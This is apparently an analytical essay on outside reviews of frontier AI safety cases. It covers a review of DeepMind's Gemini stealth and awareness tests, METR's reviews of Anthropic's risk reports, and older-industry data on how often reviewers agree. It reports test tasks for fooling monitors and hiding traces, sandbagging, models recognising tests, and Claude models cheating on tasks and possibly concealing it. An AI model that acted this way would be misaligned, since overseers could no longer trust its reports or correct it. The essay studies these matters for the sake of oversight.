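The reviewers weighed the test results by comparing likelihoods, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. They found moderate support for the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks and does not reliably show the aware behavior those tasks measure. They found only weak support for the safety-relevant claims that the model lacks the stealth and awareness that would matter in real use.

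One reason is that the tests overlap. In nine of the eleven awareness tasks, the model has to notice that it cannot finish unless it edits a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. If each failure were three times as likely in a model that lacks awareness as in one that has it, eleven independent failures would favor "lacks awareness" by about 177,000 to 1 (3^11), but three would favor it by only 27 to 1 (3^3).

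Most of the stealth evidence came from two of the five tests. In one, the model has to hide traces of its actions, and in the other, it has to word prohibited content so that a monitor misses it. A third test, which measures whether a model can sway people's decisions undetected, seemed to the reviewers to be mostly about persuasion. Models succeeded in 35–56% of attempts.

The reviewers also objected to the "at least one" form of claim B because guidance on safety cases discourages it. This objection is weak on its own. If claim A is true, lacking either ability is enough, and a second line of argument should make the case stronger. But both lines can fail for the same reason. Suppose each half of claim B has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that both halves are wrong is 4%. But a sandbagging model could hide both abilities from the tests. If sandbagging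 accounts for half of each 20%, the chance rises to about 11%.

The team did not publish numbers of this kind, because it considered the likelihoods too subjective and the tests too interdependent. The two members who weighed the evidence found that doing so forced them to examine the material from different angles, but that the outputs were not directly useful. When weighing the evidence, the team treated the persuasion test and one other stealth test as weak support for DeepMind's claim, but in a counter-case it treated both as weak evidence against the claim.

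### Three counter-cases

The first counter-case is that the tests cannot establish that Gemini lacks the two abilities. It combines six arguments, including that the tests are narrow and that Gemini may have sandbagged, and any one of them would be enough if it were strong. The second is against relying on human oversight. DeepMind had not specified who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut the model down. Reviewers of AI output also get tired, face time pressure and come to trust the AI.

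The third counter-case is that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the organization behind it. The company might update the model after the tests, for instance, or the model might tamper with the software that tests it. All the counter-cases are meant to show that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, not to prove that Gemini will cause severe harm.

The second counter-case is the most specific to DeepMind's argument. The third would count against almost any AI safety case that consists mainly of test results. Part of the first is just as general. The reviewers note that systems capable of severe harm typically have to meet failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which nobody knows how to demonstrate by testing behavior alone. A reviewer who applies that standard will reject every case of this kind, which avoids false acceptances, but a company board would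 learn little about whether this case was better or worse than others. The reviewers attribute the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

### What the first reading caught

Many of the concerns in the final review already appeared in the team's pooled notes from the first reading. All the participants also saw that the case was incomplete. This suggests that several people reading separately for a short time can find much of what a long review will find. However, the first reading may not show what an unstructured reading would find, because the members had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before.

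Members with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety engineering spotted more at this stage. The reviewers call the correlation clear but give no figures. With only six people, a correlation must exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

At the end of the project, the team went back to its early notes and found four significant points that it had not developed:

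- DeepMind had considered whether the model can scheme, but not whether it tends to.
- DeepMind had treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, although it could be partial.
- A model does not need stealth if the monitoring is ineffective.
- DeepMind called this an inability argument, but its reliance on oversight made it look like an argument about control.

These points matter, yet they were dropped despite a structured process. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* has since examined the first one directly, with tests on three later Gemini models, some with hidden goals planted in their instructions. In one test, the model reviews an upgrade to a system that detects scheming and has a chance to find an excuse to reverse the upgrade.

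The reviewers checked the logic and listed 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already published ten of these, and the reviewers quote it describing some thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary", which covers most of an eleventh. The most important addition is probably that a model's surroundings can supply what it lacks, so it could do harm with less awareness and stealth than DeepMind tested for. For example, an engineer might paste details of the network into a prompt, or software might chain together steps that each look harmless.

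### How much to trust the review

The review shows that outsiders can find serious problems in a published AI safety case, but it does not measure how reliably they do so. One team reviewed one case, with no second team or alternative method for comparison. The appendices do not report how many defeaters each reviewer found or give any agreement statistics. Each branch of the argument had one main checker, so no branch had two independent lists of defeaters to compare.

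Barrett and colleagues credit Assurance 2.0 with helping them find the problems, but their team includes a co-creator of the method, who is poorly placed to judge whether another method would have found them too. The team also set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. This is a sensible way to counter the optimism of a case's authors, but it makes the review more useful for its objections than for its overall verdict. Anyone can check whether DeepMind's paper defines severe harm, but rating the tests' support as "weak" or "moderate" takes judgement, and another team might have rated it differently.

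It is also unclear whether DeepMind used the safety case to make any decision. The test results appear in the 2025 model card, where Google concluded that the model was unlikely to pose a significant risk of severe harm. But the card accompanied a public preview, while the safety case was about internal use. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory, and the company had not tied these tests to explicit criteria for accepting risk. The reviewers held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, which is demanding if DeepMind meant the case as research.

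The review came too late to influence a decision. DeepMind had limited the case to immediate successors of its models within four months, and the review appeared after eleven months. By then Google had assessed Gemini 3 Pro, which solved three of eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. The reviewers think closer contact would have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing information before spending more time on it.

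DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has sections on threat models, scope and key assumptions for loss of control, and the reviewers had wanted more detail on all three.

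## What has METR found when reviewing Anthropic's risk reports?

DeepMind's reviewers worked mainly from a published paper and published their findings eleven months after it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has usually had more access to Anthropic. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published reviews of five Anthropic arguments that Claude models pose little risk of catastrophe. METR judges each argument separately from its conclusion, and has often reached different verdicts on the two.

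| Review | Anthropic's claim | METR's access | Conclusion | Argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, written answers, calls with staff | Agrees | Mostly clear, with three significant issues |
| March 2026 | The same for Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agrees | Several sub-claims weak |
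| May 2026 | Risk from Opus 4.6 automating research and development is very low | Report and some unpublished material | Agrees | Inadequate |
| 20 October 2026 | Risk from misaligned models is low | Internal version of the report only | Agrees, as a best guess | Far from adequate to rule out misalignment |
| 5 November 2026 | Risk from automated research and development is low | Private report and extensive internal data | Agrees | An early warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

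### The pilot report

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, considered whether Opus 4 might take harmful actions on its own that help to bring about a later catastrophe. They went through nine routes, such as planting back doors in code or poisoning the training data of future models. Three general claims support their conclusion that the risk is very low:

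- Opus 4 is unreliable at long, complex tasks.
- On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the first claim and "mostly" agreed with the other two. Its main objection was to the second. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning (its "chain of thought") before it answers. Anthropic argued that a deceptive Opus 4 would have to plan its deception without using this reasoning, which Anthropic considered very unlikely. METR replied that hiding a goal may take no planning. Training could make it a habit, and monitors reading the model's reasoning would then find very little.

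The same gap affects Anthropic's alignment tests, which look for signs of goals the company did not intend. A model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test. Anthropic's second claim does not rule this out, because it covers only complex tasks and recognizing a test could be a simple one. METR still thought the whole scenario unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

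METR also questioned Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 had not learned to hide its cheating. When Anthropic caught the model cheating on its training tasks, it trained the model against doing so, which could have taught it to cheat more discreetly. The main evidence against this was that mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning had declined at the same rate as cheating in its code. Anthropic argued that a model learning to conceal its cheating would have dropped the mentions faster, but METR saw no clear reason to expect that. METR rated this flaw in the argument as minor, even though it considered the training against cheating one of the most concrete ways in which Opus 4 could have become misaligned and good at hiding it.

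Anthropic had also tested its auditing methods by planting a hidden fault in a model, which auditors were able to find. METR was not surprised, because the planted misbehavior was common and easy to trigger. METR was worried about rare or subtle faults.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published review lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. The counts fell because Anthropic revised its report after the earlier draft and answered other points directly. These revisions are the closest thing to a reply from Anthropic, and they mean that METR's review partly shaped the report Anthropic published.

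### Anthropic's internal review

Anthropic published a second review of the pilot report, which Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote for the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team. The team's job here was to criticize its colleagues' argument. Frontier AI safety cases rarely have two published reviews, but a concern that appears in both is not necessarily confirmed.

However, METR received a draft of the internal review soon after starting work, so any concern on both lists could have come from that draft. For the same reason, the overlap between the two lists can't be used to estimate how many flaws were missed. A concern that only METR raised is better evidence of what an outsider adds, because the internal team had the chance to raise it and METR knew it was missing from the team's draft. METR also saw a draft of the stress-testing team's review of the Opus 4.6 report, so that pair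 of reviews has the same problem.

Anthropic could get a cleaner comparison at almost no cost by keeping the internal draft from METR until METR has submitted its own list.

### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 report

By February 2026 Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a new sabotage report with four general claims. The second was that Anthropic's alignment tests had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals, and the third was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the second claim but marked itself "uncertain" about the third.

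The second claim loses much of its value if the third is false. Suppose the tests would expose a model with dangerous goals 90% of the time. A clean result then favors "no dangerous goals" by 10 to 1. If the model often recognizes the tests, so they would expose it only 30% of the time, the same result favors "no dangerous goals" by about 1.4 to 1, which is very weak evidence.

METR was doubtful because it expected Opus 4.6 to recognize many of the artificial scenarios in the tests and knew of misbehavior that the tests had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against 5 for its predecessor, though it did not use identical methods to look for cheating. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. This misbehavior suggests that the tests could have missed other things, although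 it does not amount to a dangerous goal.

The evidence about the model's abilities was also thin. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which 0 of 16 employees believed that Opus 4.6 could be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that three of the 16 had originally thought this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. Anthropic had not described the follow-up in enough detail for METR to tell whether it cleared up a misunderstanding or put pressure on the employees.

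METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said its confidence rested partly on the fact that Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. This is reasonable evidence about the model, but it was not available before the release, so METR's verdict in March does not show what METR would have advised then.

METR reviewed two versions of the report, the one it received on 11 February and Anthropic's revision of 3 March. In the second review, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One significant issue was that Anthropic had considered only reinforcement learning as a source of dangerous goals, although earlier stages of training might also produce them. The other was that Anthropic had not stated in testable form which abilities sabotage would require.

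These are large faults in a safety argument, yet METR gives the same overall verdict in both reviews, in almost the same words. Its agreement must therefore have depended on other things, such as its own tests and the model's record in use. METR (2026) recommends the first review because it shows what the reviewers thought of the first version of Anthropic's report.

METR changed some of its judgements between drafts after Anthropic gave it private answers. It had listed a significant issue with Anthropic's check for training tasks that reward power-seeking. METR reduced this to a minor issue after Anthropic described the results in more detail, although METR also learned that the automated scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, which staff had given a basic check. METR dropped two other issues from the list after Anthropic explained itself in private.

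Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at carrying out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It later told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

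### A true conclusion with too little support

METR's verdicts on Anthropic's conclusion and on its argument differed most in May 2026, when METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that a model might take over research and development from people. Anthropic claimed that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 doing this, in any field, was very low. METR (2026) agreed because of its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. It wrote that it would likely have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

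Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research, and so add to the danger, well before fully automating it.

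METR updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) to account for changes that Anthropic was planning. METR still held that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

In a strict safety case regime, the developer bears the burden of proof, so this safety case would have failed. METR effectively agreed that the risk was low, but not that Anthropic had shown it was low. A board member who heard only that "METR agrees" would probably assume it agreed on both points.

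METR's rating scale in the two sabotage reviews makes this confusion more likely. METR rates an issue "critical" only if it is severe enough to make METR disagree with the report's key conclusion, or likely to change that conclusion. It rated no issue critical in either review. But if METR already believes the conclusion for its own reasons, even a fatal flaw in Anthropic's reasoning may not qualify. Under the Assurance 2.0 rules, by contrast, one unresolved defeater leaves the top claim unsupported, whatever the reviewer knows from other sources.

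### October 2026

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long. According to a commentary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's argument in the *Risk Report* (2026) is more elaborate than before. It claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior in general, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, an objection METR had made in both of its sabotage reviews. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

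In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Safeguards and alignment training contributed less to their confidence. They called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the report. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

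That last doubt matters more than the agreement, because a method that would return "low" at several levels of risk gives little information about the actual level. The verdict also won't hold for long, because it relies on the model's limited capabilities. Good safeguards might protect against the next model too, but that model will be more capable, so the main reason for agreeing in October will be weaker.

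The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, had access to Anthropic's internal report, which contained examples that the company had withheld from the public version. These examples led them to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report could therefore have reasoned correctly and still been too confident in the monitoring.

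### What redactions hid

The redactions in the earlier pilot report had seemed fairly harmless. They covered technical details such as how Anthropic trained its models and filtered the data. Anthropic marked each one in the text, and METR found them justified on balance. Only the redactions about how much larger Opus 4's training run was than earlier ones, and about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, mattered to METR's assessment. METR asked Anthropic to summarize that information for the public, and the final report describes in general terms what Anthropic had shared.

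METR thought that publishing the five passages redacted from the Opus 4.6 report would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the facts it disclosed only in private messages. Some of those facts had changed METR's ratings, so they mattered at least as much to the review as the redacted passages.

By November 2026, the public could check much less. METR had spent time inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published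 a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure what to make of it. A second team might therefore judge it differently, but none can review it without Anthropic's permission.

In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

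In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the technology writer Brinsa compares the public and private versions of the August report. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. Its private central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was as consistent with 1.3 as with 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

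### Statements METR had to take on trust

Even with unredacted documents, a reviewer depends on the developer for facts about training that nobody else has observed. For the pilot review, METR tried to manage this with an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that Anthropic had to confirm or deny. Two of these were that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce its performance on dangerous tasks, and that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform during training. Others concerned whether the chain of thought fairly represented the model's reasoning.

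METR asked Anthropic to let employees see the company's answers so that they could object to anything they knew was wrong. It also arranged to interview staff who had not seen the answers, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account contained no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check, because if an answer were wrong and one relevant employee in five knew it, a single interview would miss the error 80% of the time. Ten interviews would miss it about 11% of the time.

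In one of its answers, Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure is dangerous because a model penalized for its reasoning may learn to write more innocent reasoning without changing its behavior. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

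Nothing suggests that Anthropic tried to mislead METR, and Anthropic itself found and disclosed the problem. But the first answer was on a point that METR had identified in advance as important to its assessment, and METR learned of the problem only by asking a follow-up question. METR asked for further detail on five topics in all. It is hard to know how many other answers would have changed under the same scrutiny.

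METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, although Anthropic explained its method and shared some supporting details. Effective compute measures the size of a training run after allowing for better algorithms, and Anthropic used it to argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. METR also had to accept Anthropic's statement that it had received no whistleblower reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks. METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence that its monitors were accurate but did not test the monitors itself. It had considered testing them on its own collection of AI misbehavior, but that collection did not closely match what Anthropic was monitoring for.

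Some claims were untestable because of how Anthropic had worded them. METR complained that Anthropic never said how much misbehavior, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals. It also found few falsifiable predictions about the long tasks that Opus 4.6 could complete. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, a writer on AI risk, argues that companies across the industry do not yet make structured, standardized claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, so talk of auditing them is premature. More access does not help much with untestable claims, because the reviewer would not know what to look for.

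### How independent is METR?

METR has disclosed several reasons to question its independence, including that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it has worked from a research center that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) and concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

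The terms of the reviews gave Anthropic a good deal of control. METR worked on the pilot report under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic reviewed the text before publication. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the Opus 4.6 review and the October 2026 review, but did not. METR reworded one minor issue in the Opus 4.6 review to reveal less about the model's training, and says that its major conclusions did not depend on the missing information. METR reports no redactions and no changed conclusions in the October review.

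A veto can distort the record even if nobody uses it, because reviewers may soften their criticism to avoid one. METR had some protection in the Opus 4.6 review because Anthropic let it say publicly that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review never appeared. For the November work, Anthropic could redact nonpublic information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and say whether they mattered to its findings.

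METR's agreement with Anthropic all five times is weak evidence of whether it is a lenient reviewer. If the risk really was low each time, a strict reviewer would have agreed as often as a lenient one. METR's criticism is more informative, because a reviewer anxious to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish that the company's evidence was inadequate, or that its models might already have crossed a warning threshold. However, criticizing an argument is much less disruptive to the developer than telling it to stop using a model, and METR has not yet had to publish a verdict of that kind on Anthropic.

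In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Friendships and shared offices are harder to rule out in such a small field. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. If one of these organizations reviewed a report that METR had already judged, without first seeing METR's verdict, readers could tell how much of that verdict was peculiar to METR.

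## Do independent reviewers of the same argument find the same flaws?

No frontier AI safety case seems to have two published reviews by people who hadn't seen each other's findings. The closest evidence comes from older industries. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006), two people separately read three real safety cases and marked every piece of faulty reasoning they noticed, and their lists had little in common.

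### Two reviewers, three safety cases

Both reviewers were members of the research team and knew the basics of logical fallacies. The team had found eight public safety arguments and chose three that a reader could follow without expert knowledge of the industry.

The first was for a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically in European airspace, to make room for more traffic. The reviewers read only its nine-page argument diagram. The second was a 22-page argument that a clay formation in Switzerland could safely hold radioactive waste for ten million years. The third was a preliminary argument for managing Europe's whole airspace as one system, and the reviewers read two pages of its diagrams.

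Each of the two reviewers highlighted passages they thought were faulty and wrote notes explaining why. They then pooled their notes and agreed on which ones described real fallacies.

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Distinct fallacies | Found by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft separation | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Waste repository | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

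The last column can be calculated from the others. In the first case, the reviewers noted 15 and 18 fallacies, 33 in total, but only 29 were distinct, so four must be on both lists. In the repository case, they later agreed that one of the three passages A had flagged was sound, which left two. Across the three cases they found 45 fallacies, only eight of which (18%) were on both lists.

A and B would appear to agree much more closely if we compared only their totals. They found similar numbers of fallacies in two of the cases, and both considered the repository case the most convincing of the three. Two reviewers can therefore rank safety cases similarly and still send the developers very different lists of things to fix.

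### What one reviewer saw and the other did not

The four shared fallacies in the aircraft case all belong to a type called "using the wrong reasons", in which the evidence does not bear on the claim. For example, the developers claimed to have enough evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. In three of the four supporting statements, they said only that someone had specified parts of the training, which does not make the training good.

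The case repeated one faulty inference of this type 15 times. B flagged every instance, but A flagged the first few and then ignored the rest. The tallies imply that A flagged it four times and that these are the four fallacies on both lists. If the repeated inference counts as a single flaw, A found 12 different flaws and B found 4, with only one in common.

Each reviewer also flagged two passages of ambiguous or misleading language, but they chose different passages. Only A objected to generalizations from too little evidence (four times) and to conclusions that did not match the argument (three times). Only B noticed a piece of missing evidence.

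The two reviewers agreed more about the whole-airspace case. Both noticed that its two arguments left out interactions between regions, such as one controller handing an aircraft over to the next. B found six passages unclear, including the two that A found unclear. But only A flagged irrelevant points (four) and missing evidence (two instances).

Greenwell and colleagues suggest that A found a greater variety of fallacies because A had more training in logic. That is plausible, but with one person of each kind it is impossible to separate training from personal habits, such as A's ignoring repeats.

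The reviewers seem to have differed mostly in what they noticed. When they compared their findings, they withdrew only one recorded objection, the one about the repository. This suggests that the extra flaws a second reviewer finds are mostly real, although these two were colleagues working on the same paper and may have accepted each other's points too readily.

Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers to get a fuller list of fallacies, not to measure consistency. They report no kappa, and it would be hard to calculate because it requires a count of the items that both reviewers judged sound, and a safety case has no fixed number of places where a flaw could be.

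### Estimating what both reviewers missed

The ecologists' method for counting fish, called capture-recapture, can give a rough estimate of how many flaws A and B both missed. For reviewers who work independently, the formula is:

estimated total = (A's count × B's count) / overlap

For the aircraft case, this gives an estimate of 15 × 18 / 4 = 67.5, or about 68 fallacies, of which the reviewers found 29. For the whole-airspace case, it gives 10 × 8 / 4 = 20, of which they found 14. The repository case has no estimate because the overlap is zero.

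El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, studied the method as a way to decide whether to inspect a piece of software again. The formula above tends to be inaccurate when the counts are small, and they describe a correction by Chapman that adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. This correction lowers the estimates to about 60 and 19. It also gives an estimate of two for the repository case, as if A had found everything, but B found nothing there, so B's list gives no information about how much A missed.

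Even the corrected figures are only illustrations. The estimate for the aircraft case depends heavily on how the reviewers treated the repeated inference:

| Treatment of the repeated inference | A | B | Both | Distinct | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As the reviewers flagged it | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 | 68 |
| If A had flagged every repeat | 26 | 18 | 15 | 29 | 31 |
| As a single flaw | 12 | 4 | 1 | 15 | 48 |

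The safety case and the kinds of flaw each reviewer noticed are the same in every row, but the estimated number of undiscovered flaws is 39 in the first, 2 in the second and 33 in the third. The third estimate also depends on a single flaw that both reviewers found. If they had found two flaws in common and each reviewer's count had stayed the same, the estimated total, including flaws already found, would be 24 instead of 48.

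The formula also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose a safety case has 20 obvious flaws and 20 subtle ones, and a reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each obvious flaw and a 10% chance of finding each subtle one. On average, two reviewers would find 18 flaws each, 13 of them in common. The estimated total would be 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25, when the true number is 40. Together the reviewers would have found 23 flaws, so they would think they had missed two when they had missed 17.

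Reviewers with different specialties cause the opposite error. If one looks mainly for bad logic and the other for bad engineering, their lists will overlap less than chance would predict, so the estimate will be too high. Something similar may have happened with A and B, since A flagged several types of fallacy that B never flagged.

El-Emam and Laitenberger found in simulations of two-person inspections that Chapman's version worked best, and that following it led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting anything twice. However, *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that no version is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates are substantially too low. Both findings can be right, because an estimate that is too low can still justify another inspection.

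### Later studies of safety cases

Safety engineers have since tried to make reviews more consistent, but have done little to measure whether they succeeded. *Systematic Evaluation of (Safety) Assurance Cases* (Chowdhury, Wassyng and colleagues, 2020) breaks a review into small checks, partly to make it more repeatable. For instance, the reviewer checks that the top claim names a system and the property it should have, and that the developer has recorded possible rebuttals.

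Chowdhury and colleagues tried their content checks on a safety case for a coffee cup, and their notation check on a plan to reduce aircraft separation in African airspace. They did this themselves because they thought a full-scale evaluation would be very difficult to arrange at that stage. There was no second reviewer, so the exercise couldn't show whether the checks make reviews more repeatable. One check requires every claim to be unambiguous, but A and B disagreed about ambiguity in the aircraft case. Two reviewers would probably agree about notation, such as whether a box in a diagram has the right shape, but such details seldom matter for safety.

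Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, do report agreement figures, for the easier task of judging objections that someone else has already written. They used data from an earlier study in which a language model wrote about 170 defeaters for two industrial safety cases. One case was for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other for the equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Two safety experts scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on three points: what the flaw was, where in the argument it lay, and why it mattered. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was low:

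| Safety case | What | Where | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control | 0.38 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Collider protection | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The experts agreed most on "where", probably because they could check it against the diagram. They agreed least on "why" for the cruise control, giving the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters (56%). Chance alone would produce 57% agreement.

Kappa is low partly because both experts gave most of these defeaters the top score. But they also disagreed about which ones were weak. The first expert marked down 20 of the 75 and the second marked down 25. The published totals imply that only six or seven were marked down by both, about as many as if each expert had picked at random.

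These experts read the same objections and still disagreed about which gave a good reason, so reviewers can disagree even about a flaw they have both seen. Some of the disagreement may arise because the same person can score an item differently on another day. The objections were also machine-written and often generic, so the experts may have differed over how much vagueness to accept.

### Two hospital teams

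A safety case can only address dangers that somebody has thought of, and there is better evidence on how consistently teams identify dangers. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, examined the work of two teams at hospitals in the same English health service trust. In 2009, both teams had analyzed how staff used the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. They used failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team maps a process, lists the ways each step could fail, and scores each failure for severity, probability and ease of detection.

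The two teams divided the process into the same five main steps, but of the 50 failures each team listed, only 17 were on both lists. That is 20% of the 83 distinct failures, close to the 18% overlap between Greenwell's reviewers.

The teams also gave very different scores, so they disagreed on which failures to tackle first. The method requires multiplying the three scores, which makes small disagreements larger. If one team gives a failure 3 for severity and 8 on the other two scales, its total is 3 × 8 × 8 = 192, while a team that rates the severity at 4 gets 256, a third more.

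Capture-recapture gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 possible failures, which would mean the teams missed 64. Shebl and colleagues' comparison of the teams' work with three years of incident reports from the hospitals provides a partial check. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type the teams had identified. Seven of the other nine were doses that staff had failed to give. This was the most commonly reported problem, and neither team had listed it.

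Comparing the two teams' lists could not have revealed the missed doses, because both teams overlooked them. More participants might have helped, since only 14 of the 70 invited staff took part. But the incident reports were a different kind of evidence, because they did not depend on what people in the meetings thought of.

Even reviewers given the same list of failures still disagree on the scores. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy center separately scored 34 failures that a facilitator had written down. For half of the failures, the scores on at least one ten-point scale differed by more than five points. When the staff met to settle the scores, they also removed two failures and added four.

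### Seven teams and an ammonia plant

The European Union paid for a larger comparison between 1998 and 2001, in which seven teams from six countries analyzed the risks of the same ammonia storage plant (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*). The teams included Britain's Health and Safety Executive and specialists from research institutes, a university and a consulting firm. The plant had a refrigerated tank holding up to 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurized tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks.

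The organizers did a good deal to help the teams agree. Every team received the same documents and answers to questions, and could join the same site visit. The teams settled on common assumptions before they started. The organizers also assumed a denser population around the plant than there was, because estimates for distant, low-risk areas would have varied more. Seven teams working separately for different clients would probably have differed more.

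The teams' estimates nevertheless differed widely, both in how often accidents would happen and in how much harm they would do. Teams that estimated probabilities mostly agreed on which accidents mattered most, even though they gave very different frequency estimates for the same accident. Teams that did not weigh accidents by probability could reach completely different conclusions about which ones mattered most.

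A plant manager can use a ranking of dangers to decide what to fix first, but a ranking is not enough for a safety case whose top claim contains a numerical limit, such as a chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10 million per year. Two teams could rank every danger in the same order and still disagree on whether the system meets that limit.

Each team's stated uncertainty is a poor guide to these differences. Lauridsen and colleagues recall an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which the teams' error ranges were much narrower than the spread between their estimates. A decision-maker who saw only one team's report, including its error range, would have thought the answer far more certain than it was.

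Differences like these can come from the methods or from the people using them. An exercise in 1988–1990, described in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, was designed to separate the two. One team would analyze a site with a computer program called SAFETI, first in a fast mode and then in a detailed one. A Dutch ministry would run the fast mode independently. Comparing the two fast runs would show how much the team mattered, and comparing the first team's two runs would show how much the method mattered.

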